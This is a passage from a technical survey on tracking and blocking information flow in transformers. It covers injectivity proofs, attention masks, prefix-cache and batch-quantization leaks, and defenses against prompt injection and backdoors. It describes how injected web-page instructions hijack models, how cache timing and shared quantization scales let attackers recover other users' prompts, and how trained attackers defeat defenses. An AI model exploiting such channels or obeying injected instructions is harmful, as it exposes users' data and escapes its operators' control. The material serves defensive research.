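- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The steps may use any selection of training examples.

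To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and define *h*(*θ*) as the squared distance between their final vectors when the model has weights *θ*. Since *h* is analytic, it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a line in a plane. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is nonzero. If the prompts differ at the last position, they set the weights so that the final vector is the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. Otherwise, they make one attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same final vector. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair shares a final vector is also zero.

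Training almost surely does not move the weights onto the exceptional set, because the argument for the initial weights applies again after every gradient descent step. Each step is an analytic map that, outside a set of measure zero, only stretches and bends the space of weights. It cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume, so the weights still have a density after the step.

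Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from four datasets, compared the last-position vectors of about 5 billion pairs at every layer, and found no collisions. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.001 apart, a thousand times the distance that would have counted as a collision. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They again found no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs for each of two small models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all positions in one layer. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly, in an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens.

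### What injectivity means for noninterference

Two different fillings of a marked span make different prompts, so by the theorem they produce different final vectors. The result also holds for states inside the network. The state at position *i* does not depend on later tokens, so it is the last-position state of the prompt cut off at *i*. The first *k* layers are also a shallower transformer whose weights have a density. The labels are therefore exact for input tokens. For example, changing the token at position 10 changes all 2,912 states that the sound rules label.

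Noninterference concerns the output, but the theorem doesn't cover the final normalization and softmax, which could still give two different vectors the same next-token distribution. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues sketch an extension that covers this step. The proof needs only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different distributions, and they obtain one by choosing the output matrix so that each prompt makes a different token the most likely. In an unmodified model, any two fillings of the span therefore give different distributions, whatever the surrounding text, so exact span-level noninterference fails. Exact concept-level noninterference fails too, because two texts that differ in a concept are different prompts.

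The argument seems to extend to a fixed coordinate inside the network. For one prompt and two values of the coordinate, the distance between the outputs is again an analytic function of the weights, and it is not zero everywhere if later layers can carry the coordinate to the output. The argument may not cover a direction that someone finds by studying the trained model, because that direction depends on the weights and could be one of the few that have no effect on the output with those weights.

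These results do not show how large the differences are. A model can be injective whether changing the prompt shifts its probabilities by one part in a trillion or reverses its decision. The most likely next token is often the same for many prompts, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only 50,000 possibilities.

The theorem also assumes that weights are real numbers. A computer can represent only finitely many settings of the weights, and a finite set has measure zero, so in principle every actual model could be an exception. The evidence about actual models comes from the collision tests, which Nikolaou and colleagues repeated on models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits without finding a collision. These tests compared internal vectors, so rounding could still make two output distributions equal, particularly when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token.

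Finally, an engineer can create collisions deliberately. If two tokens have the same embedding, swapping them changes nothing. Swapping whole spans also changes nothing at the last position if a mask blocks every route from the span to that position. The proof doesn't cover this case because it needs a setting of the weights that lets the last position read the token that differs, and the mask rules out all such settings.

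### Removing labels by running the model again

Sound labels on input text therefore cannot shrink in an unmodified model. A system with fewer labels must either change what the model reads or get some labels wrong.

Siddiqui and colleagues change which documents a model reads when it answers questions from a labeled set. Suppose some documents are trusted and others are not. The system first generates an answer from all of them. It then uses perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token, to measure how well the model predicts that answer from the trusted documents alone. If perplexity rises by no more than a chosen tolerance, the system considers the untrusted documents unnecessary. It discards the first answer, generates a new one from the trusted documents, and labels it trusted. With more than two labels, it searches down the lattice for the least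 restrictive ones that pass the test.

Tests of this method used Llama 2 models and three datasets. In the first, each question came with 14 documents of invented personal data, and the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. On news articles, the smaller model assigned the correct, less restrictive label in 57% of the 647 cases that allowed one. But in 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it dropped a label that the answer needed. A better label was possible in 20 conversations with an agent, and the method found it in 17 of them with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one.

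These mistakes affect the quality of the new answer more than its safety, because the estimate of influence only determines which documents to exclude, and the model writes the answer without those documents in its input. The excluded documents can still leak some information, because they help determine the answer's label. For example, the system may label its answer public if a secret document repeats a public one, and secret if the two conflict. Someone who sees only public answers can then learn something about the secret document from whether an answer appears. The method also needs extra runs of the model, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of documents.

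### Graded labels from attention

Another approach is to replace the yes-or-no label with a number. Applications often build prompts by filling placeholders in a template, for example with a user's question or a web page. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, estimate which placeholders a reply used from a single forward pass. They start from a bound on one attention head. If the head at position *t* gives the weight *a* to an earlier position *s*, a small change at *s* changes the head's output by at most

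*a* · *c* · (size of the change),

to first order, where *c* depends on the head's matrices and the current activations. The bound covers both the content that the head copies and the effect of *s* on the attention weights.

Xu and colleagues then chain these bounds across layers. After each layer, the label's strength at a position is at most the sum of two terms. The first is its previous strength times a local factor, and the second is the sum of the strengths at earlier positions, each multiplied by its attention weight and further local factors. If no chain of attention leads from a placeholder to the output, the label's strength there is zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so this never happens without a mask, and a tracker needs a threshold below which it drops the label.

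No threshold on attention is safe, because the bound covers only small changes. Xu and colleagues describe a head that divides its attention between a fixed position with a score of zero and a placeholder containing a number *u*, with a score of 20*u*. When *u* = −1, the placeholder's attention weight is about 0.000000002, so its label would be negligible. When *u* = 1, the weight is nearly 1 and the model's answer changes. They call this the attention version of an implicit flow through a branch that was not taken. Methods that measure sensitivity to small changes, such as GIF, can miss influence in a similar way when the model is very confident. High attention does not prove influence either, since a head's matrices can erase all the information it receives.

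Sightline therefore learns from examples which attention patterns indicate real use. It records how much each head attends to a placeholder while the model produces the reply, and a simple classifier turns these values into a score. Three other language models judged whether the reply visibly reflected the placeholder, and their judgments served as the correct answers for training and testing. This criterion is much weaker than noninterference. The injectivity theorem implies that practically every placeholder affects the output distribution, but 12–14% of them were judged not to be visibly reflected in the reply.

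The researchers set the threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. To miss at most 1% of true flows, they take one random true flow from each of, say, 999 groups of related code repositories and use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. If a new flow comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it falls below the threshold at most 1% of the time. On code from 2,103 groups that the classifier had not seen, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. The best competing method on each model removed 22–38%.

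This guarantee holds on average over applications that resemble the calibration data, not for any particular reply. An attacker who designs a prompt to evade the classifier breaks the assumption behind it. In one test with attackers, which used a calibrated miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent's actions, and a policy that used the remaining labels still blocked all 34 attack attempts.

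### Reconstructing flows from logs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the fact to check whether text from an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It does not use the model's internals. It first looks for the source's content in the action, using an inserted marker, matching strings, and similarity of meaning between whole texts or fragments. If it finds nothing, it looks for implicit influence by asking a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source.

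Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real flow. NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels in agents, missed 92 and raised 106. Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or stored and retrieved later. The design of each scenario determined the correct answer, so the benchmark measures agreement with the intended flows, not with interference inside the model. NeuroTaint has no bound on its error rate. Its decisions depend on similarity thresholds and on another model's prediction of what the agent would have done, along with that model's own confidence score.

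### Guarantees that leave out implicit flows

FIDES has a formal guarantee for secrets, but it covers only explicit flows. Garby and colleagues use LLMbda to show what this omits. In LLMbda, if a secret determines which function a program runs, everything the function computes gets the secret's label. They note that without this rule, LLMbda would ignore control flow, as FIDES does. A program could then test each bit of a secret number and send a constant 0 or 1 for each, revealing the whole number without ever copying it, and every message would count as public.

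The corresponding shortcut in a transformer is to treat the attention weights as fixed and follow only the content that the heads copy. The tracker would miss a flagged number that affects a head's scores but not the content it copies. Garby and colleagues observe that such guarantees are weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Language models are a clear case, since the same prompt text can serve as information and as an instruction. For example, a retrieved web page that contains an instruction to recommend a certain product can determine the answer even if the model copies none of the page's wording.

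## Attention masks as an exact barrier between tokens

An attention mask can stop a label on input text from spreading, because it closes routes between tokens that are open in the unmodified network. Every decoder-only transformer already has a causal mask, which keeps position *i* from attending to later positions. Each head replaces the scores for those positions with minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are exactly zero. A web page late in a prompt therefore cannot change the states at earlier tokens. To contain a marked span *S*, an engineer can add a rule that no position outside *S* may attend to a position inside it, at any layer or in any head.

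### The proof

Under this rule, the internal states at all positions outside *S* are the same no matter which tokens fill *S*. The proof is by induction over layers.

Before the first layer, the state at an outside position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence, and neither changes with the filling.

Now suppose that after some layer, every outside state is the same for all fillings. In the next layer, a head at an outside position *i* outputs Σ *a*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ · *W*, where the sum runs only over outside positions *j* up to *i*. By assumption, each *x*ⱼ is the same for every filling. Each weight *a*ᵢⱼ is too, because the head computes it from queries and keys at outside positions, and the softmax divides by a total over only those positions. Normalization and the MLP work within position *i*, so the state at *i* after this layer is the same for every filling.

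If the last position is outside *S*, the next-token distribution doesn't depend on the span's content, so span-level noninterference holds exactly, whatever the surrounding text. This extends to the whole reply because the software appends each sampled token outside *S*, so the same argument applies to the next token.

Positions inside the span may still attend to the text before them, since this only moves information into the span. But the mask must block every position outside the span from attending to it, not just the one that generates the reply. If a comma after the span can attend to it in layer 5, the last position can get the span's information from the comma in layer 6.

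In the earlier example with 100 tokens and 32 layers, a label on the token at position 10 reached 2,912 states. With the mask, it reaches only the 32 states at position 10, provided the tracker does not pass labels through attention weights fixed at zero.

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes a one-layer version of this result, in which a transformer layer ignores the content of positions that carry a special marker. The argument also holds without a causal mask. *LEAP* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models, in which tokens can also attend to later ones. *LEAP* appends extra rows to the input as probes. The original rows attend only to one another, so the probes cannot change the model's ordinary predictions.

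### Why the mask has to act before the softmax

Discarding what a head copied from the span is not enough if the head computes its weights as usual, because the flagged tokens would still affect the weights of the others.

Suppose that, in the earlier head with one open and one flagged position, the open key has a score of 0 and the flagged key a score of ln 3. Their exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Setting the flagged value to zero leaves 0.25 of the open value. If different content in the flagged position lowers its score to 0, this becomes 0.5, so the flagged score still leaks into the output through the softmax's denominator.

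Masking before the softmax replaces the flagged score with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The open key then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0) = 1 in both cases.

Another option is to delete the flagged weight after the softmax and rescale the rest to sum to one. In exact arithmetic this gives the same result, since 0.25/0.25 and 0.5/0.5 are both 1. On a computer, however, the flagged score affects how the open weight is rounded. If the flagged score is high enough, the open weight rounds to zero and cannot be rescaled to one.

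A finite penalty isn't a barrier. Subtracting ln 10 (about 2.3) from the flagged score of ln 3 reduces that key's weight from 0.75 to about 0.23, but a filling that raises the score by the same amount restores the weight to 0.75. Programmers often use a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. This works as long as the exponential rounds to exactly zero for every score the model can produce.

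### Length, position and other routes

The proof, like the span-level definition, compares only fillings of the same length and position. But the length of a name or address can itself reveal information. Software can hide this length by padding every span to a fixed size.

The choice of what to mask must not depend on the secret either. Suppose the bank's software masks the line with the applicant's age only if the applicant is over 60. The model would then read some ages and not others, and its output could reveal whether the applicant is over 60.

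The proof also relies on attention being the only step that moves information between positions. Some models replace part of their attention with recurrent layers, which update a running state at each token and carry it forward. An attention mask has no effect on that state, so the span's content can pass through it to later positions. For these models, *What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) combines the mask with a recomputation of the state without the span. In all ten models tested, with or without recurrent layers, replacing the span's content with other content of the same length left every activation outside the span identical to the last bit.

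Mixture-of-experts models can give information another route between tokens. They have several MLPs, called experts, in a layer, and a router that assigns tokens to them. In some designs the tokens compete for a limited number of places, so a token in the span could take a place that would otherwise have gone to a token outside it. Researchers have shown that this competition can leak data between users whose requests a server processes together.

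### Caches

A server stores the keys and values it has computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Most serving software also reuses them across requests that begin with the same text, which is known as prefix caching.

Reusing stored keys and values can defeat a mask. Suppose a server processes a loan application without a mask, and then receives the same application with the age line marked. Because the tokens are identical, the server may reuse the keys and values it stored the first time. But it computed those for the text after the age line when that text could attend to the age. They already contain information from the age line, so masking it now is too late.

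vLLM, a widely used serving program, identifies each block of cached values by its tokens, all the tokens before it, and extra values such as image hashes, according to its documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*. The page doesn't list the attention mask. Requests can include a "cache salt", an arbitrary string that limits reuse to requests with the same string. An engineer could therefore use a different salt for each mask.

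Prefix caching also creates a timing channel. The first token of a reply arrives sooner if the server has already cached the beginning of the prompt. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes an attacker who submits guesses at another user's prompt and measures this delay to find out which guess begins the same way. A mask inside the network doesn't prevent this, because the server looks up the cache by the tokens, including those in the masked span. The observer in the noninterference definition sees only the next-token distribution, so the proof doesn't cover timing. Giving each user a separate cache closes the channel between users, but *Mirage* (2026) notes that the server then can't reuse common prefixes across users.

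*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that prefix caching can change a model's outputs, although the vLLM documentation also states that it "won't change model outputs". The experiment ran 80 multi-turn tool-calling tasks, with the model always choosing the most likely token and processing one request at a time. Without caching, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten configurations. With caching, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from the uncached run in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. The runs differ because they add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, caching changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

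These rounding differences can leak information about a masked span. If the cache holds the application with one age but not with another, the age determines whether the server reuses or recomputes its results for the text that follows the age. The two versions can then get different replies even though the server applied a correct mask to both.

### Other requests in the same batch

Servers usually process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can also affect rounding. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order in which low-level programs on a graphics processor add numbers depends on the shape of the input. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the number of requests in its batch changes. The values of the other tokens do not affect this rounding.

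If the span's length is fixed, this variation doesn't depend on the span's content, so it reveals nothing about it. But it does interfere with testing, because an auditor who replaces the span and sees a small change in the output can't tell whether the mask failed or the batch size changed.

Software can remove the noise by always adding numbers in the same order, but this is considerably slower. In one test by Gond and colleagues, 11 simultaneous requests ran at 931 tokens per second normally and at about 415 when one of them needed a reproducible answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34%. LLM-42 generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in windows of a fixed size, and discards those that don't match. It reached 911 tokens per second in the 11-request test.

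Dynamic quantization can let one request's content influence another's. To save time, a server may round activations to 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. If it uses one scale for the whole batch, the step between neighboring values is

(largest activation − smallest activation) / 255.

If the activations range from 0 to 2.55, the step is 0.01 and an activation of 0.234 becomes 0.23. If another token's largest activation rises to 25.5, the step grows to 0.1 and the same activation becomes 0.2. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, used this effect to recover the text of another request in the batch. The attacker observes the probability of the most likely token in their own output, then tries candidate tokens for the victim's text until one reproduces that probability. In completed runs on three small language models, the attack recovered 99.6–100% of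 tokens, but many runs on text unlike the model's training data timed out. Variation between servers would also make the attack harder in practice.

The same effect can bypass a mask within a single prompt. The server initially processes many of the prompt's tokens together. If those tokens share a scale, large activations in the span can change the rounding at positions outside it. Giving each token its own scale eliminates this channel. Foerster and colleagues found that most language model servers already do this for 8-bit integers, but that vLLM's built-in mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers used a shared scale by default.

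Taint tracking can find such channels before a model is deployed. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) number the users in a batch and track these numbers through the model's operations. For each value, their checker stores only the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. If the two differ, the value mixes data from several users. Label creep is much less of a problem here than within a prompt, because a correctly built network has no operation that combines different users' data.

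Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face. It proved noninterference between users for 361 files and found leaks in 269, all caused by an operation that computes a quantization scale across the batch. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. The proofs do not cover timing. Each proof also applies to only one fixed set of input sizes, so a server that accepts prompts of many lengths would need a proof for each length.

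### Several levels of trust

Masks can also enforce policies with more than two classes. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes Contextual Integrity Verification to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions in a web page or other input take over the model's behavior. The method gives every token a trust level based on its source, ranked from highest to lowest as system, user, tool, document and web. Gupta's examples use 100 for the system prompt, 80 for the user and 20 for a web page. A cryptographic tag ties each token to its level and position, so an attacker can't relabel a token without detection.

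Gupta's main theorem is that if position *p* has lower trust than position *q*, the final state at *q* has zero derivative with respect to the embedding at *p*. If this holds for all embeddings, the state at *q* doesn't depend on the token at *p*. This would be an integrity guarantee, since untrusted text could not influence trusted states.

The mask in Gupta's paper does not provide this barrier. It sets the attention score to minus infinity when the query has lower trust than the key, which stops a token on a web page from reading the user's question. A user token that comes after the web page has higher trust, so the mask lets it read the page, but the proof assumes that the attention weight is zero in this case. The paper repeats the error, giving the mask twice in the same form and elsewhere describing low-trust tokens as lacking access to high-trust text.

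The mask as printed guarantees confidentiality, meaning that low-trust states can't depend on high-trust text. This follows from the same induction over layers, because each position reads only text of equal or lower trust. Reversing the inequality in the mask would make the theorem true, so that high-trust states couldn't depend on low-trust text.

Even a correct theorem about trusted positions would not necessarily protect the reply. Gupta gives each generated token the lowest trust level found in the text before it. If the prompt contains a system prompt, a user's question and a web page, the reply has a trust level of 20. What it can read depends on the direction of the mask:

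| Trust level of the generating position | Can read under the printed mask | Can read under the reversed mask |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (web) | Web page | System prompt, question, web page |
| 80 (user) | Question, web page | System prompt, question |
| 100 (system) | System prompt, question, web page | System prompt |

Under Gupta's labeling rule, the model would write its reply from the web page without access to the question if it used the printed mask. The reversed mask would let it read everything, including any instructions hidden in the page. The theorem would hold for the system prompt and the question, but the causal mask already protects these when they come before the page, as they usually do. An exact guarantee for the reply requires the reversed mask and a trust level of at least 80 for the generating position, which prevents the reply from using the web page at all.

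It is also unclear whether the mask covers every layer. Gupta describes replacing "20 decoder layers" of Llama-3-8B, but Gond and colleagues report that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B has 32. If 12 layers ran without the mask, information from untrusted text could reach any later position through them.

Gupta tested the system on 346 attack prompts, 100 from a new collection and 246 from an earlier survey. None succeeded, whereas 54% of the first set and 48% of the second succeeded against the undefended model. On ten categories of harmless tasks, 93.1% of the output tokens matched those of the undefended model, and the average response time rose from about 4.4 to 9.2 seconds. The outputs probably wouldn't match this closely if the reply tokens couldn't attend to the system prompt, as the printed formula implies, so the tested code may differ from the formula.

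Resisting a fixed list of attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are impossible. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model, with no added defense. When they trained another language model to rewrite the attacks, up to 97% succeeded.

Gupta's ablation tests fit the conditions of the proof better. When the cache did not store trust levels, 9.4% of attacks succeeded in contexts of about 8,000 tokens. When the mask used a soft penalty instead of minus infinity, 1.2% succeeded.

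### What a mask cannot separate

If a mask stops every position outside a span from attending to it, the reply can't depend on the span's content, so the model can't summarize a web page in that span or answer questions about it. When no outside position needs the text, replacing it with a fixed placeholder would give the same guarantee. A mask is more useful when some outside positions are allowed to attend to the text and others aren't.

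Defenses against prompt injection are usually less strict than an exact barrier. They let the model use untrusted text as data but try to keep it from following instructions in that text. Shilov and colleagues add learned gates to the attention scores before the softmax. For each head, a gate reduces the attention that one type of token, such as trusted text, gives to another, such as tool output. The gates for Llama-3.3-70B are only 46,080 numbers, and the rest of the model stays unchanged.

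The gates barely affected performance on ordinary tasks and reduced the success rate of the strongest trained attacker from 99% to 1% on Llama-3.3-70B and from 97% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B. But the gates never close completely, and an attacker with access to the weights of GPT-OSS-20B could still succeed on half of the test cases, using about three times as much computation as against the undefended model.

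Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, add a learned bias to the attention scores, based on the sources of the two tokens. Their formal goal allows untrusted text to influence the output, as long as the output doesn't reflect instructions in that text. The bias strongly suppresses attention to external content only for tokens in the model's own reply. User tokens that come after a web page can still attend to it, and the reply can attend to those user tokens, so information from the page can reach the reply indirectly. They report attack success rates near zero, but noninterference would require closing this indirect route as well.

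Masks have a more basic limitation for flagged features, because they can separate positions but not the features within a position's vector. In the bank's loan application, the words "graduated in 1983" indicate both that the applicant has a degree and roughly how old they are. If the model represents both facts in the residual stream at the same token, a mask that hides the age there also hides the degree.

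Masking only some heads is more selective. Researchers do this in experiments called attention knockout to find which connections a model relies on. But an unmasked head can still copy any information in the vector that its matrices let through. If the bank wants its model to use the degree but not the age, it has to change the vector itself.

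## Removing a feature from the residual stream

Suppose the bank has found a direction *u*, of length one, that represents an applicant's age. The simplest way to change the vector is to project this direction out at one site, replacing the activation vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*.

For example, if *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), then *u*·*h* = 2 and *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The component along *u* is zero at this site for every input, but the rest of the vector can still vary. A common variant, clamping, subtracts (*u*·*h* − *b*)*u* instead, which fixes the component at a chosen value *b*, such as its average over many texts. This often does less damage because zero may be far from any value that occurred in training.

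A projection at one site has the same weakness as the late reset in the network with two numbers. It can't undo what earlier layers have computed from the feature, and later layers may write along *u* again.

The order of projection and normalization matters too. In the earlier RMSNorm example, the vectors (3, 4) and (3, 0) have different first entries after normalization. If the second entry is the flagged one, setting it to zero after normalization doesn't remove that difference. Setting it to zero before normalization gives (3, 0) in both cases, so the result no longer depends on the flagged entry.

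### Projecting everywhere, or editing the weights

To keep later layers from restoring the component, the engineer can project after every write to the stream, starting with the token embeddings. If every projection uses the same *u*, *u*·*h* is zero at every position and layer. If the engineer projects only once per layer, the MLP can read what the attention block has just written. If each layer has its own direction, only the component along that layer's direction is constant there.

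The engineer can get the same result by editing the weights. Every block writes to the stream by multiplying some internal vector *z* by an output matrix *W*. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) gives the edit, known as weight orthogonalization, as

*W*′ = *W* − *uu*ᵀ*W*.

Since *u* has length one, *u*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, so *W*′*z* has no component along *u* for any *z*. If the engineer edits all the attention and MLP output matrices, their biases and the embeddings in this way, the stream starts with no component along *u* and no block adds one. If the embeddings are left unedited, the component stays the same from layer to layer but still depends on the token. The method also works only if each block adds its output directly to the stream. Some models first normalize the output and scale each entry by a different learned factor, which can reintroduce a component along *u*.

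A model edited in this way can fail the test for coordinate-level noninterference, because the edit keeps the coordinate constant in ordinary use but doesn't make the model insensitive to it. If a tester overwrites *u*·*h* with 5 in a middle layer, the later blocks still read the 5, and the output changes. Keeping the coordinate constant is enough for containment, since a constant carries no information, but information about the feature may still be present in other directions.

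*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) edits weights to counter backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model. The method estimates a direction in each layer from the difference between average activations with and without the trigger, then edits the layer's output matrices so that the layer writes nothing along that direction. Across six backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B.

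Each edited matrix cannot add anything along its own layer's direction. Earlier layers can still write along that direction, because the edits start at layer 12 and the directions differ between layers. The evidence that the backdoors are gone therefore comes from the attack tests. Editing all 34 layers of Gemma lowered the success rate of one attack from 3% to 0% but raised the loss in general capability from 0.2% to 4%.

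The edits can also damage neighboring features. In the same test, removing only the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, because this direction overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. When Kim and colleagues adjusted the edit to preserve four of those directions, the rate rose by about 6 points.

### Clamping a sparse autoencoder latent

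A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made list of directions to remove. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), it computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑₙ꜀*h* + *b*) and *ĥ* = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where each latent *z*ᵢ is the strength of one dictionary direction *f*ᵢ, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction of *h*. The reconstruction is never perfect, so *h* = *ĥ* + *e* for some error vector *e*. To clamp latent *i* to a value *c*, the engineer can use either of two edits:

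- discard the error: *h*′ = *ĥ* + (*c* − *z*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ
- keep the error: *h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *z*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ

Both edits set only the coefficient of *f*ᵢ in the sum over latents to a constant. The component of *h*′ along *f*ᵢ can still vary, because other dictionary directions are not at right angles to *f*ᵢ.

Discarding the error *e* usually makes the model worse, since *e* contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Keeping it lets that material through without a label. A sound taint tracker would have to label *e*, because *e* depends on all of *h*, but people name only the latents, not the error.

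The error can even contain the clamped feature. Training often penalizes the size of the latents, as *Position* (2025) describes, which makes the encoder underestimate them. For a single feature of strength *a* along *f* and the loss (*a* − *z*)² + *z*, the best *z* is *a* − 0.5 if *a* is larger than 0.5, and zero otherwise. If the engineer sets *z* to zero and keeps the error, 0.5 remains along *f* whenever the feature's strength was at least 0.5, and nothing remains when the feature was absent. Later layers can therefore still detect whether the feature was present, though not how strong it was.

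*ESSI* (2026) removes concepts from an image generator using the edit that keeps the error. It checks the result with a probe on the activations themselves, because the concept may survive in unselected latents. A concept often spreads over several latents, so choosing which ones to edit is a separate problem.

### LEACE

The methods so far require the engineer to supply the direction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead uses labeled examples to find the smallest edit that hides a concept from every linear classifier. Let *X* be the representation and *Z* the concept label, for example old or young. In the paper's terms, *X* linearly guards *Z* if, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form *Ax* + *b* has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual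 predictions' losses.

They prove that this condition is equivalent to two simpler ones:

- *X* has the same mean in every class.
- Every entry of *X* has zero covariance with every entry of *Z*.

One direction of the proof takes a few lines. Consider any linear predictor. Within a class, its average loss is at least the loss of its average prediction, and because it is linear, its average prediction is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, that is one and the same prediction for every class. A constant predictor that always gives it does at least as well. For the converse, they show that if two class means differ, some linear predictor beats every constant under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The condition on covariances follows from

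Cov(*X*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ) = P(*Z* = *j*) · (E[*X*ᵢ | *Z* = *j*] − E[*X*ᵢ]),

where *Z*ⱼ is 1 for members of class *j* and 0 for everyone else.

An edit *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b* therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when *P*Σ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between representation and concept. Many matrices *P* satisfy this, including one that erases everything. LEACE is the choice that changes *X* least in mean squared distance:

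*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − E[*X*]).

Here *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The matrix *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*, and *Q* projects onto the column space of *W*Σ_XZ. The formula subtracts the mean from *x*, whitens the result, isolates the part that covaries with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts that part from the original *x*.

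A two-coordinate example shows how LEACE differs from an ordinary projection. Suppose both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, their covariance is 0.5, and only the first differs on average between old and young applicants. An ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with half the second, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second and has the same mean for both age groups. The average squared change is then 0.75 instead of 1. After the replacement, the first coordinate minus half the second is zero for every applicant. The two groups' means also become equal, but only on average over data like that used for fitting.

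Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors that BERT, an early language model, produced from short biographies. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of how differently the profession classifier treated men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the measure rose to 0.158.

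### Concept scrubbing

To remove a concept from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edits one layer at a time, because an edit in layer 3 changes the activations in layer 4. After fitting the first layer's edit, they apply it to that layer's activations, run the result through the next layer, fit that layer's edit, and continue to the last layer.

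They used this to remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from seven language models. Prediction error is in bits per byte of text, a logarithmic form of perplexity. Each additional bit per byte halves the typical probability the model gives each byte.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Part of speech scrubbed | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
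| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Removing as many random directions as the concept occupies barely hurt prediction, so the damage comes from which directions the edit removes. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. Scrubbing with SAL, an earlier method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features, was worse still, at 3.16 to 4.69 bits. Part of speech is an extreme case because almost every sentence depends on it, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts. They also place each edit just after normalization, so the normalizing divisor can still depend on the part they remove.

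### Why linear erasure falls short of noninterference

The next layer's MLP is nonlinear, so it can still recover a linearly guarded concept. Linear guardedness would rule out influence if everything after the edit were linear and the output were a single prediction of the concept. Suppose a coordinate *g* is 0 for young applicants, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for old ones. Its mean is 0 in both groups, so no linear predictor of age from *g* beats a constant, and LEACE leaves *g* unchanged. But two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(*g*) + ReLU(−*g*), which is 1 for every old applicant and 0 for every young one.

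Guardedness also concerns averages over a population, whereas noninterference concerns every pair of inputs. Even in a purely linear network, the output for one applicant can change a lot when the class means are equal.

### Nonlinear erasure

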